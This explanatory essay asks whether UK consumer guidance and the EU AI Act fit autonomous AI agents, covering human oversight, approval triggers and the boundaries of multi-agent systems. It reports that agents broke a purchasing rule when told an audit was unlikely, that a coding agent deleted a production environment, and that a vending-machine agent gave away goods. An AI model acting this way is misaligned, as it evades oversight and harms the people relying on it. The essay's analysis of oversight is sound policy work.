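# Do existing AI rules and guidance fit autonomous agents?

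## What the rules assume and what agents do differently

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions to pursue a goal, with limited human involvement in each step. It acts through software tools such as a web browser, a company's order database, a payment service or an email account. An agent sends the email, books the ticket or pays the bill itself, while an ordinary chatbot leaves the user to act on its answer. Legislators and regulators wrote much of today's AI law and guidance with systems in mind that produce an output for a person to review, such as a credit score, a shortlist of job applicants or a draft letter. They also tended to assume a single system with one identifiable supplier. Lawyers, regulators and researchers disagree about how well those texts fit agents.

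### A refund, action by action

Suppose a UK online retailer uses an agent to handle refunds, and a shopper reports that a kettle delivered three weeks ago has stopped working. The agent reads the message, finds the purchase in the order database and retrieves the returns policy. It then has to decide whether this is a claim for faulty goods or a change of mind, because the shopper's rights depend on it. A buyer can reject faulty goods for a full refund within 30 days, but a buyer who has changed their mind about an online purchase has 14 days from delivery to cancel. The agent classes the kettle as faulty, works out the refund, instructs the payment service to send it, emails a returns label and corrects the stock record, all without an employee reading anything.

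Every later action depends on the classification. If the agent treats the message as a change of mind, it applies the 14-day limit, refuses the refund and wrongly tells the shopper in writing that she has no right to one. A system that only drafted replies could make the same mistake, but an employee could catch it before the shopper saw it.

The shopper may have an agent too. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, an announcement of 2 December 2026, describes nearly this case. A "dot", the company's personal agent, finds that a TV its user bought a few weeks ago is on sale for $300 less, checks the store's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. If the store also uses an agent, two systems from different organisations can settle the refund after a single human approval. They form a multi-agent system, which is two or more agents whose actions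 affect one another, whether they are run by one organisation or several. Each agent has a delegation chain, the sequence by which a person's authority passes to an agent and from it to any further agents it calls on.

The second agent creates a new kind of risk. If the store mistakenly listed the TV at a tenth of its price for ten minutes, few people who already own the TV would notice. Thousands of personal agents might, and the store's agent would honour the price-match policy each time. Each agent would have done what its owner wanted. This kind of harm is called an interaction risk because it arises from how agents affect one another, and it may not appear when each agent is tested alone.

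Both kinds of agent are on the market in late 2026. Dots are available worldwide on most paid ChatGPT plans. Meta launched its own personal agent, Muse, in the UK on 24 November, and the UK's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA, 2026), expects similar products there in the coming months. Among businesses, *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion reported scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%. The figures come from 1,719 respondents, more than a third of them at the larger organisations, and Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, cautions against reading the survey as a count of all firms.

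### Two assumptions

The human-pace assumption is that a person has time to understand, approve or stop an AI system's decision before it causes harm. It appears in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026), where the CMA asks businesses to keep a "human in the loop" who actively checks whether the agent's decisions are correct.

People use "human-in-the-loop" for quite different arrangements. In the strict sense, it means that a person approves each decision before it takes effect. Human-on-the-loop means that a person supervises and steps in only when needed, which requires a stop control, a mechanism that halts or restricts the system. In the CMA's own refund example, someone with appropriate experience should regularly review the agent's exchanges with consumers. This fits neither description well, because the reviewer checks conversations that have already taken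 place. That may be good enough for kettle refunds, since the retailer can find the shoppers it wrongly refused and pay them, but it would be a poor safeguard for an action that nobody can reverse.

Many products fall between these arrangements. *Designing Loyalty*, an issue brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes a spectrum from agents that pause for approval before each action to agents that run entire workflows unsupervised, and treats an agent's place on that spectrum as a design choice. The dot in OpenAI's example has an approval trigger, a condition set in advance under which an agent must stop and ask a person. The dot may look up prices and policies freely but asks before it requests money.

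The single-system assumption is the premise that we can assess risk and assign responsibility one bounded AI system at a time. It appears in the same CMA guidance: "Regularly check how well an AI agent is performing." The business should confirm that the agent delivers the right results, behaves as intended and complies with consumer law. In the case of the mispriced TV, the store's agent could pass all three checks, and so could every dot. The CMA reasonably addresses one business about the agent it controls, but this leaves nobody with the task of checking what the agents do together.

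Neither assumption is unique to Britain. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that the European Union's AI Act tacitly assumes that systems have clear bounds at deployment, that their risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that distinct actors with clear roles can divide the responsibility. It describes the Act's approach as arguably appropriate for traditional and even generative AI, but brittle for agents. It illustrates this with an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude found drinks that employees wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to people who asked. Anthropic later tried again with better models and a second agent as "CEO". Results improved at Anthropic's offices, but the same set-up lost over $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal and gave away a games console.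 These were 2025 models, so their failure rate is weak evidence about current ones. The form of the failure is still relevant, because the losses built up over many small actions, and a reviewer looking at any one discount might well have let it pass.

### Who answers for an agent, and under what kind of rule

Much AI regulation divides duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. In the kettle case, the retailer is the deployer. The software firm that sold it the refund agent is the provider of the system, and a third company may be the provider of the underlying model. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the gaps in what these parties know about one another's work. The shopper's dot fits these roles less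 neatly because, although OpenAI is its provider, its user is a private person rather than an organisation.

The texts that set these duties also differ in force. Laws are binding, and a public authority or court can enforce them. Under UK consumer law, for example, a business that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. Guidance is non-binding advice from a public body on how to meet a duty or manage a risk. The CMA's text on agents is guidance, though the law firm RPC, in *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, treats it as a useful sign of what the CMA will expect when it uses its enforcement powers. Technical standards are specifications, usually agreed in a standards body, for how to build, test or document something. Firms adopt them voluntarily unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. The EU AI Act sets binding duties and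 uses standards and a voluntary code of practice to fill in the detail. A complaint that "the rules" do not fit agents may therefore concern a statute that takes years to amend or guidance that a regulator can revise much faster.

### Does machine speed defeat rules made in advance?

In *Delegation Without Living Governance*, Rohde (2026) makes a strong version of the argument that existing governance does not fit agents. Most governance, Rohde argues, sets rules in advance, engineers the system to comply, and holds someone accountable after the outcome. This worked while oversight could keep up, as when an inspector examined a factory's goods or an auditor read a bank's books. It fails with agents because they take over operational judgment, the continuous choice of what to do next under uncertainty, and exercise it thousands of times in sequences that no committee could reconstruct, let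 alone review as they happen. If an AI system carries out a chief executive's strategy through thousands of small decisions that nobody reviews, the executive keeps authority in name only. Rohde adds that complex systems tend to drift into failure through many small shifts, each defensible, so an investigation after the accident comes too late.

Two older ideas from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, support the argument. Norbert Wiener showed that delay degrades feedback control. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety holds that a regulator needs at least as many different responses as there are disturbances it must counter. Rohde extends Ashby's law from variety to speed, but Wiener's point about delay is enough to support the argument. As a remedy, Rohde proposes a "Governance Twin", an independent layer of software that monitors an agent while it runs, detects drift and gives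 people a way to intervene.

The paper is conceptual and does not test any rule on a real agent. Its one practical case is a cyber operation reported in 2025, in which people chose the targets and approved escalation while AI agents did much of the work in between. The case shows that an approval can contain little information about the steps that follow it. But those people were attackers, so their approvals are weak evidence of how well compliance duties work in a lawful firm. Rohde also grants that rules made in advance remain "necessary but insufficient", which is a much milder position than claiming that they fail.

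The opposing view is that many rules are technology-neutral. They state what a business owes people, whatever means it uses, so they don't depend on predicting what a system will do. For example, a retailer may not mislead a customer about her right to a refund, however its agent reaches its decision. The CMA tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent as they are for an employee, even when another firm designed or supplied it. On the day Muse launched, the CMA repeated that the same consumer rules apply to agents as to any other product. Knights' *CMA publishes guidance on the use of agentic AI in consumer-facing businesses*, a law firm's note, concludes that the agent is not a party to the contract, so the customer's claim is against the business. The CMA and Britain's data-protection, financial and communications regulators set out how existing frameworks apply to personal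 agents in *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a statement from their cooperation forum, the DRCF.

This kind of liability also gives a firm a reason to build its own fast checks, without a regulator having to design them. That reason is stronger when victims are more likely to notice the error. A shopper who receives a confident but wrong refusal may believe it, in which case the retailer pays nothing.

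The CMA and Rohde are partly answering different questions, and separating them narrows much of the dispute. The CMA's claim is about who is bound by the rules and who pays, and Rohde gives no argument against it. Rohde is concerned with whether anyone can control the system before the damage occurs. A duty that applies to an agent may still do little to stop it in time.

### Four ways a rule can fail to fit

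A coverage gap occurs when a rule does not apply to an agent at all. Most agents count as "AI systems" under the EU AI Act, but Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most of the Act's substantive obligations apply only to high-risk systems. Systems are classed as high-risk because of their intended use, either in regulated products or in eight listed areas such as education and the administration of justice. An agent that refunds kettles is in neither group, so the Act's duty to design for human oversight, for example, does not apply to it.

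A rule may cover an agent but impose an unworkable duty, meaning one that nobody can carry out. If a regulator required a person to understand and approve every refund before payment, a retailer with a few hundred requests a day could comply by hiring staff, though it would lose most of the benefit of using the agent. Hiring staff would not work for a firm whose agent takes thousands of interdependent actions an hour. A duty can also be unworkable because a business lacks information. The CMA expects a business that buys in an agent to check that the supplier took appropriate steps to train it, but a small retailer may have no way of finding out.

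An organisation may also comply in full without preventing the harm, which makes the duty ineffective. The mispriced TV is an imagined case, but *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) offers experimental evidence on a related point, whether agents follow a legal rule in their instructions. The study used twelve language models as purchasing assistants in a simulated company and told them that purchases over $1,000 must go to suppliers with a certain environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. When the instructions gave the rule only as a command, ten of the twelve models complied 100% of the time. When the instructions added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell to 34% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash but stayed at 100% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Under identical conditions,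 the models' overall compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%.

The CMA asks businesses to think about how they will prompt an agent to respect customers' rights. On these results, a business could do so conscientiously and still run an agent that breaks the law. However, the models tested were mostly open-weight and did not include the strongest available in late 2026. The results are evidence that written instructions alone are not a sufficient safeguard, but they don't show that the guidance as a whole is inadequate, because the CMA also asks for testing and monitoring, which might catch the problem.

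Lastly, a rule may be sound in principle but lack the detail needed to follow it. The CMA wants "regular" review by someone with "appropriate" experience and "quick" correction of faults. Businesses know from custom what these words mean for a human sales team. But an agent can repeat one mistake across a thousand conversations in a morning, so a monthly review and an hourly one are very different safeguards. A business cannot tell from the guidance which would satisfy the regulator.

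Each kind of misfit needs a different repair. A coverage gap usually needs a legislature, whereas a regulator or standards body can often supply missing detail. An unworkable duty has to be replaced with one that somebody can perform, such as a limit on what the agent may spend without asking. An ineffective duty needs an additional safeguard. It is also the hardest misfit to prove, because someone must document a case in which an organisation complied and the harm still followed, whereas a lawyer can find a coverage gap by reading the text.

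## The EU AI Act: can a person oversee an agent in time?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them while they are in use. This requirement does not apply yet. In June 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that postponed the duties for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. For systems used in the eight areas listed in Annex III, the start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems in products that other EU safety laws regulate, it is now 2 August 2028, according to the online edition of *Article 14* at artificialintelligenceact.eu.

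Employment is one of the eight areas, so an agent that screens job applicants is high-risk, unlike the retailer's refund agent. A general-purpose office agent is harder to classify because a customer could use it for either job. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that, under draft guidelines the European Commission published in May 2026, such a system counts as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses throughout its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone is not enough if those uses remain feasible and foreseeable. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) exempts people from the deployer's duties when they use AI for purely personal, non-professional activity, so a shopper has no duty under the Act to oversee her own agent.

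### What the overseer must be able to do

A large employer might use a recruitment agent to read applications, compare them with the job requirements, email rejections and book interviews. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* first requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively during use. Under paragraph 2, this oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including under misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. For the recruitment agent, the main risk is discrimination. Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can build these measures into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or both.

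Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable an overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". A recruiter who oversees the agent must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly and monitor it for anomalies. For example, she might need to know that it reads scanned CVs badly and to see that its rejections have doubled since yesterday.

Under the same paragraph, overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically on a system's output. This applies particularly when a system supplies information or recommendations for a person's decision. That wording fits a recruiter who reads a ranked shortlist and then chooses whom to interview. It fits less well once the agent has sent the rejections, because the recruiter can no longer question its judgement before candidates are turned down.

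The overseer must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar that halts it in a safe state. For the recruitment agent, a safe state could mean that it sends no more emails and applications wait in a queue for a person.

Only paragraph 5 of Article 14 requires human approval before anyone acts. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, two competent people must separately confirm the match before the deployer relies on it, with exceptions for some police, migration and border uses. Legislators limited this human-in-the-loop rule to that one use, so for other high-risk systems, human-on-the-loop supervision can satisfy the article if it is effective.

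### The deployer's half

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. As deployer, the employer must follow the provider's instructions, use them to monitor the agent, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the agent may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also tell its workers before it uses a high-risk system in the workplace, and tell applicants that they are subject to one.

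Providers must specify oversight measures, but Gardhouse and colleagues read the Act as giving deployers no clear duty to implement them. They regard the duty to monitor as passive and doubt that the duty to follow instructions covers complex oversight mechanisms.

The text also supports a stricter reading, under which the deployer must carry out the provider's oversight measures. Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", which makes little sense if the deployer may skip those measures. Even on this reading, much depends on how specific the provider's instructions are. If they call for "regular monitoring" without an interval or a staffing level, an employer whose one recruiter glances at a dashboard each morning can claim to have followed them.

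### Irreversible actions, safe states and speed

The main objection from Gardhouse and colleagues is that oversight can achieve only so much, even when everybody tries to comply. Agents may act faster and on a larger scale than a person can follow, especially when several work together, and people have a limited understanding of how agents reach decisions. Some of their actions cannot be undone. A rollback needs a safe state to return to, which may not exist, and an automatic kill switch works only if somebody has anticipated the events that should trigger it. On this view, Article 14(4) naively assumes that overseers can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and halt or reverse what it does. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) gives the example of Amazon's coding agent Kiro. In December 2025, Kiro deleted a production environment, the running version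 of a service that customers depend on, and a 13-hour regional outage followed.

A defender of Article 14 can reply that paragraph 3 already deals with this, because it requires oversight to match risk, autonomy and context. Nobody would then have to watch every action of every agent, and a provider could choose measures that suit a fast system.

That reply works fairly well for irreversible actions. The power to reverse an output is useless after a deletion or a payment, but paragraph 3 lets the provider place the human decision before the action, through an approval trigger. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), a framework for agents that operate a computer much as a person would, recommends a confirmation step when the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the agent's ordinary scope. Irreversible actions may be rare. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*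 (2026), 0.8% of 998,481 actions by customers' agents appeared irreversible. However, Anthropic's own model classified the actions, and nearly half of them were in software engineering, where developers can often restore an earlier version. A recruitment agent sends far more emails, which can't be reversed once sent.

Applying Article 14 proportionately does not give an agent a safe state to stop in, but the provider can often design one. Suppose a public benefits office, another high-risk setting, uses an agent to move claimants from an old benefit to a new one. If the agent closes the old claim before it opens the new one, a halt between the two steps leaves a claimant with no income. The provider could fix this by reversing the order. Article 14 can be read as requiring the provider to create a safe state, in which case an agent that cannot stop safely should not be on the market for high-risk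 uses. But two qualifications in the text weaken that reading. The provider has to enable a safe stop only "as appropriate and proportionate", and build oversight measures into the system only "when technically feasible". A provider could rely on both phrases to defend an agent with no safe way to halt.

Paragraph 3 helps least with speed. It allows a person to supervise an agent instead of approving each step, but paragraph 1 still requires the oversight to be effective. The measures must also match the agent's autonomy, so the agents that are hardest for a person to keep up with need the strongest oversight. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, identifies four components of effective oversight: knowledge of the system, observation of its actions, control over its behaviour, and timely intervention. Article 14 provides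 for the first three but sets no time within which an overseer must be able to act.

### An illustration: 6,000 actions an hour

To illustrate with made-up figures, suppose the recruitment agent takes 6,000 actions an hour, counting every file it opens, score it records and email it sends, and a person needs 30 seconds to review each one. Reviewing them all would take 50 hours of work for every hour the agent runs, so the employer would need 50 reviewers working without breaks. If approval triggers select 2% of the actions, a person receives 120 an hour, and one reviewer can just keep up.

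How safe this arrangement is depends on which 2% of actions the triggers select. Suppose six of the 6,000 actions each hour would cause harm, for instance by rejecting an applicant because of her age. Triggers that catch 90% of the harmful actions would miss about five in an eight-hour day, and triggers that catch half would miss 24. Triggers no better than chance would catch only 2%. In every case, the employer could show an inspector a full-time reviewer and 120 recorded decisions an hour.

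If an agent takes 100 actions a minute, an overseer who needs five minutes to notice an alert, understand it and press the stop button lets another 500 actions through. If one action in ten is a rejection email and the agent has begun to misread a required qualification, it could wrongly reject up to 50 applicants in that time. The employer can write to them again if it has kept its logs and the jobs are still open. An automatic stop that took effect within a second would let through one or two actions. Rules on algorithmic trading already rely on automatic halts, but somebody has to decide in advance what should trigger them.

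In *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a European Commission forum, Sirkkavaara (2026) argues for this kind of selection. Software would score every action and send a small share to people for review, as banks do with transactions. Sirkkavaara promotes a tool for this purpose, and the post includes no figures on how many harmful actions such scoring misses. Another forum member, Remy Wehrung, replied that people should first ask why the agent has its permissions at all. Limiting permissions is a practical alternative for the recruitment agent. If it can draft rejections but not send them, a slow review delays the decision instead of letting a wrong one reach applicants.

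### How people actually approve and interrupt agents

The illustration has so far assumed a reviewer who never misses a harmful action. Recent experiments suggest that real reviewers miss most of them.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an announcement about the company's agent for programmers, reports the largest test. In it, 1,053 paid professional testers did coding work and answered permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Testers blocked it 13.6% of the time overall, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, however long the session had lasted.

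Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers worked in a test environment where a mistake would not damage their own projects. This may partly explain their poor catch rate, but it less easily explains why the rate fell during a session. The software developer Willison accepts that constant approval requests do not produce safe behaviour, but points out that the automated check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

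In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That figure proves little by itself, since most commands are safe. People reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which is more revealing. They seem to think harder about a plan than about one of many small steps, although plans may also give them more to disagree with.

Being aware of over-reliance does not seem to be enough to prevent it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six programming tasks each to complete with an agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. The instructions warned participants that code could pass the checks and still be wrong, which is close to the awareness of over-reliance that Article 14 calls for. Participants still fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects. In 79% of the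 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. A visible failure made them more attentive only briefly. They fixed half of the hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between.

Skill made more difference. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, which supports the competence requirement in Article 26, although only seven advanced programmers and six beginners took part. Participants also spent longer on the tasks where they found the defect, an average of 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. These times cover the whole task, not just the review, but they suggest that 30 seconds is optimistic for anything complicated. At ten minutes each, the 120 selected actions in the illustration would need 20 reviewers.

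If the triggers catch a share *t* of the six harmful actions each hour and the reviewer stops a share *r* of those, 6 × (1 − *t* × *r*) get through. The experiments also give rough values for *r*, the missing part of the calculation. The table uses a perfect reviewer (*r* = 1), the 39% rate from the hidden-defect study and the 13.6% rate from Anthropic's test.

| Harmful actions the triggers catch | Get through if the reviewer stops 100% | If the reviewer stops 39% | If the reviewer stops 13.6% |
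|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (chance) | 5.9 an hour | 6.0 an hour | 6.0 an hour |
| 50% | 3.0 an hour | 4.8 an hour | 5.6 an hour |
| 90% | 0.6 an hour | 3.9 an hour | 5.3 an hour |

The table shows that better triggers help little without a better reviewer. If the reviewer stops 13.6% of the harmful actions they see, raising the triggers' catch rate from 50% to 90% prevents about one more harmful action every three hours. Even with good triggers, about 95% of what the reviewer sees is harmless, which encourages the habit of clicking "approve". The table is not a forecast, because spotting a dangerous command and finding a flaw in code are different tasks from judging a job rejection.

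Outside the laboratory, people tend to move away from approving each step. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approval to active monitoring. It argues that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Article 14 contains no such general requirement, so Anthropic's argument is against a stricter law than the EU has.

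The rise in interruptions is weak evidence that users catch harm in time. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Among customers' agents, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. However, results can improve even as people intervene less. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's own staff went from 5.4 interventions per session to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

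Oversight before the agent acts looks more promising. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising an agent in a live web environment with 48 participants. Plan-based supervision was associated with fewer problematic actions, but it did not improve people's ability to intervene as strongly once such an action was visible. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, who already set controls and plan with the agent before it acts, as well as watching it work and reviewing the result.

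Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, also worry that extended use of automation erodes the skills an overseer needs. They propose building deliberate pauses into the interface, rotating overseers and training them to recognise fatigue. This is a position paper, and some of its evidence on lost skills comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing. An employer could still adopt these measures as part of the "necessary support" that Article 26 requires.

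Article 14(1) requires oversight by "natural persons", so an automated check cannot simply replace the overseer, but it can select which actions a person reviews. For example, Claude Code returns to manual approval after its automated check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Many high-risk uses under the Act are more like those changes than like everyday coding.

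### The draft standard on human oversight

Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are preparing technical standards meant to supply the detail Article 14 lacks. Once the EU has formally recognised such a standard, a provider that follows it is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement of the Act.

The human-oversight part, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. DIN, Germany's standards body, released it on 7 August 2026 and took public comments until 7 October (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). According to the summary in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft covers terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for any sector, mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. A companion draft from May, CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers logging. An employer would need logs to find the applicants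 its agent wrongly rejected.

Gardhouse and Oueslati want the standards to address agents explicitly, and one of their three priorities is explaining how a provider can meet the oversight duties for an autonomous agent. Although a standard for every sector cannot sensibly set a single reaction time or number of reviewers, it could require the provider to state how many actions an agent may take before a stop control takes effect, and to test both triggers and overseers with planted errors, as the experiments did. The employer would then know what staffing the product needs. Without such figures in the instructions, the employer can assign one competent, well-trained recruiter to the queue and have no way of knowing whether she can stop the agent in time.

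## The EU AI Act: what counts as the system?

Almost every duty the EU AI Act sets for high-risk AI, including the duty to design for human oversight, applies to an "AI system" that has a provider. It is usually obvious where the system ends when one company builds and sells the whole product, but much less so when a recruitment agent sends each CV to another company's agent for scoring. The system's boundary determines who must test what, and who must notice when something goes wrong.

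### A definition broad enough for agents

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with varying levels of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. Those outputs may be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The Act does not define an agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) regards this as deliberate, because a functional definition does not need rewriting whenever the technology changes. The paper applies each part of the definition to agents. Autonomy covers both an agent that asks before every action and one that runs unattended, adaptiveness covers an agent that accumulates memories, and influence on an environment covers changing a database or sending an email.

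The European Commission takes the same view in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a page of answers for businesses. It concludes that the existing definitions "are sufficient to cover AI agents", but calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

An agent normally contains a general-purpose model, one that can perform many different tasks. The Act regulates the model and the system built on it separately, so an agent that runs on a model bought from another company involves two regulated objects and often two providers. The definition of a system therefore covers individual agents, but it gives no way to count systems when several agents work together.

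### One hiring process, four organisations

Suppose an employer licenses a recruitment agent from a software vendor. The agent collects applications and sends each CV, with the job description, to a screening agent run by another company. The screening agent returns a score out of 100, and the recruitment agent invites everyone who scores 70 or more to an interview and rejects the rest. Both agents use a model from a fourth company.

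The vendor is the provider of the recruitment agent and the employer is its deployer. The screening company is the provider of the screening agent, but its deployer is less clear. The vendor chose the screening agent and pays for it, which suggests that the vendor uses it under its own authority. But the scores are for the employer's hiring, and the employer may not know that the screening agent exists.

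Article 25 can shift these roles. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that a deployer or other third party can take on a provider's duties by putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. If the screening company had sold a tool for comparing contracts and the vendor used it to screen CVs, the vendor would become the provider of a CV-screening system. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, warns that an organisation using a general-purpose tool for a high-risk task may also become its provider.

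The vendor would then need help from the company that made the tool, the original provider. A revised Article 25(2) in the Digital Omnibus sets out that help. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the original provider must supply technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access for testing. The duty does not apply if the original provider has "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use.

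Providers of general-purpose agents have a strong reason to include such a clause, since they must already exclude high-risk uses to keep their products out of the high-risk class. A provider that words the exclusion properly avoids both the high-risk duties and the duty to help anyone who ignores it. That is fair to a provider that never wanted to sell its agent for those uses, but it leaves the vendor responsible for a system it may be unable to test. The vendor would do better to choose a screening agent sold for recruitment. Article 25(4) would then require the vendor and the screening company to agree in writing what information, access and assistance the vendor will get.

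### Is each agent high-risk?

The screening agent is the easy case, because the Act lists evaluating job applicants as a high-risk use. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, the evaluation doesn't have to determine who is hired, as long as it appreciably influences the decision. A provider can't take a system out of the high-risk class simply by requiring a person to review its output.

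The recruitment agent is a harder case. Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems, including those that perform only a narrow procedural task or prepare for a later assessment. The draft guidelines' exempt examples from recruitment include systems that schedule interviews, organise CVs in a searchable database, or email applicants to acknowledge their applications. If the vendor also moved the 70-point cut-off to the screening company, its own agent would do little beyond such tasks, and the vendor could claim to sell only a scheduling and email tool.

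The draft guidelines reject that argument. Several AI systems count as one for classification when they jointly produce outputs that materially influence a decision about a person. The rule expressly covers agents that coordinate "through linked actions" serving a high-risk purpose. An exemption that would cover one component alone does not apply to the combined system. The exemption also does not apply to any system that profiles people, which includes using personal data to assess someone's ability to do a job.

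Hogan Lovells, another law firm, thinks some strictly procedural functions could still be exempt, particularly those put into service independently. A third company's agent that offered interview times after someone else had chosen the candidates would probably stay exempt. That seems right, since the agent has no influence on who gets an interview.

### Tests before sale and monitoring afterwards

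Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage the system's risks throughout its life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, take measures against them, and test the system before sale against metrics and thresholds set in advance. For recruitment systems, the provider itself carries out the conformity assessment, which is the check before sale that the system meets the Act's requirements.

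Choosing the metrics is difficult. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that accuracy can only be measured against a correct answer, and many agents' tasks don't have one. Their example is an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance and must balance efficiency, equity and local priorities. A CV score has a similar problem, because experienced recruiters disagree about candidates. The vendor can still test for particular failures, such as a score that changes when only the applicant's name does.

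The Act also gives the vendor a reason to test the two agents together, because Article 15(4) requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors arising from interaction with people or "other systems". The vendor can run this test with the screening agent it has under contract, at least in the version running at the time.

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs after it is sold. Under paragraph 2, the analysis must cover, where relevant, how the system interacts with other AI systems. The Act in effect treats interaction as a source of risk, and this analysis could reveal harm that neither company would find by checking its own agent.

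Suppose, using made-up figures, that 1,000 applicants with a career break receive scores spread evenly between 40 and 100, so half of them reach the cut-off of 70 for an interview. The screening agent then starts scoring such applicants six points lower. Its monitoring raises no alarm because its provider tolerates errors of up to eight points. The recruitment agent also passes its own checks because it applies the cut-off correctly. But only applicants who would previously have scored at least 76 now get an interview, which is 400 people instead of 500.

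The vendor holds both the CVs and the invitations, so it could discover this if it thought to compare invitation rates for that group. The screening company can't make the comparison unless it knows the cut-off. Neither company knows whom the employer hired or how well those people did. Article 72 allows for data from deployers but does not itself oblige the employer to share hiring records, so the vendor would need to obtain them by contract.

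### When a change makes a new assessment necessary

The tests before sale describe an agent as it was on one date, but the agent may change later. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), such a change requires a new assessment.

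Under the same paragraph, a change to a system that continues to learn is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance, at the original assessment, and described it in the technical documentation. Legislators may have been thinking of a model that retrains itself on new data. An agent can also change its behaviour while the underlying model stays the same, by storing notes from earlier work and reading them later. Nannini and colleagues count accumulated memory as a form of the adaptiveness in Article 3(1), so it is reasonable to treat it as learning here too.

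The recruitment agent might change in any of these ways:

| Change after sale | Did the vendor plan for it? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent remembers that a recruiter likes short emails | Yes, its documentation covers memory for style | No new assessment |
| The agent notes that a manager keeps turning down evening-school graduates, and adds this to its scoring requests | It planned for memory, but not for this use | Open to dispute |
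| The employer connects a background-check service | No | Probably substantial, and the employer may become the provider |
| The screening company replaces its model | Only if the documentation provides for updates | Depends on whether the pair still meets the tested thresholds |

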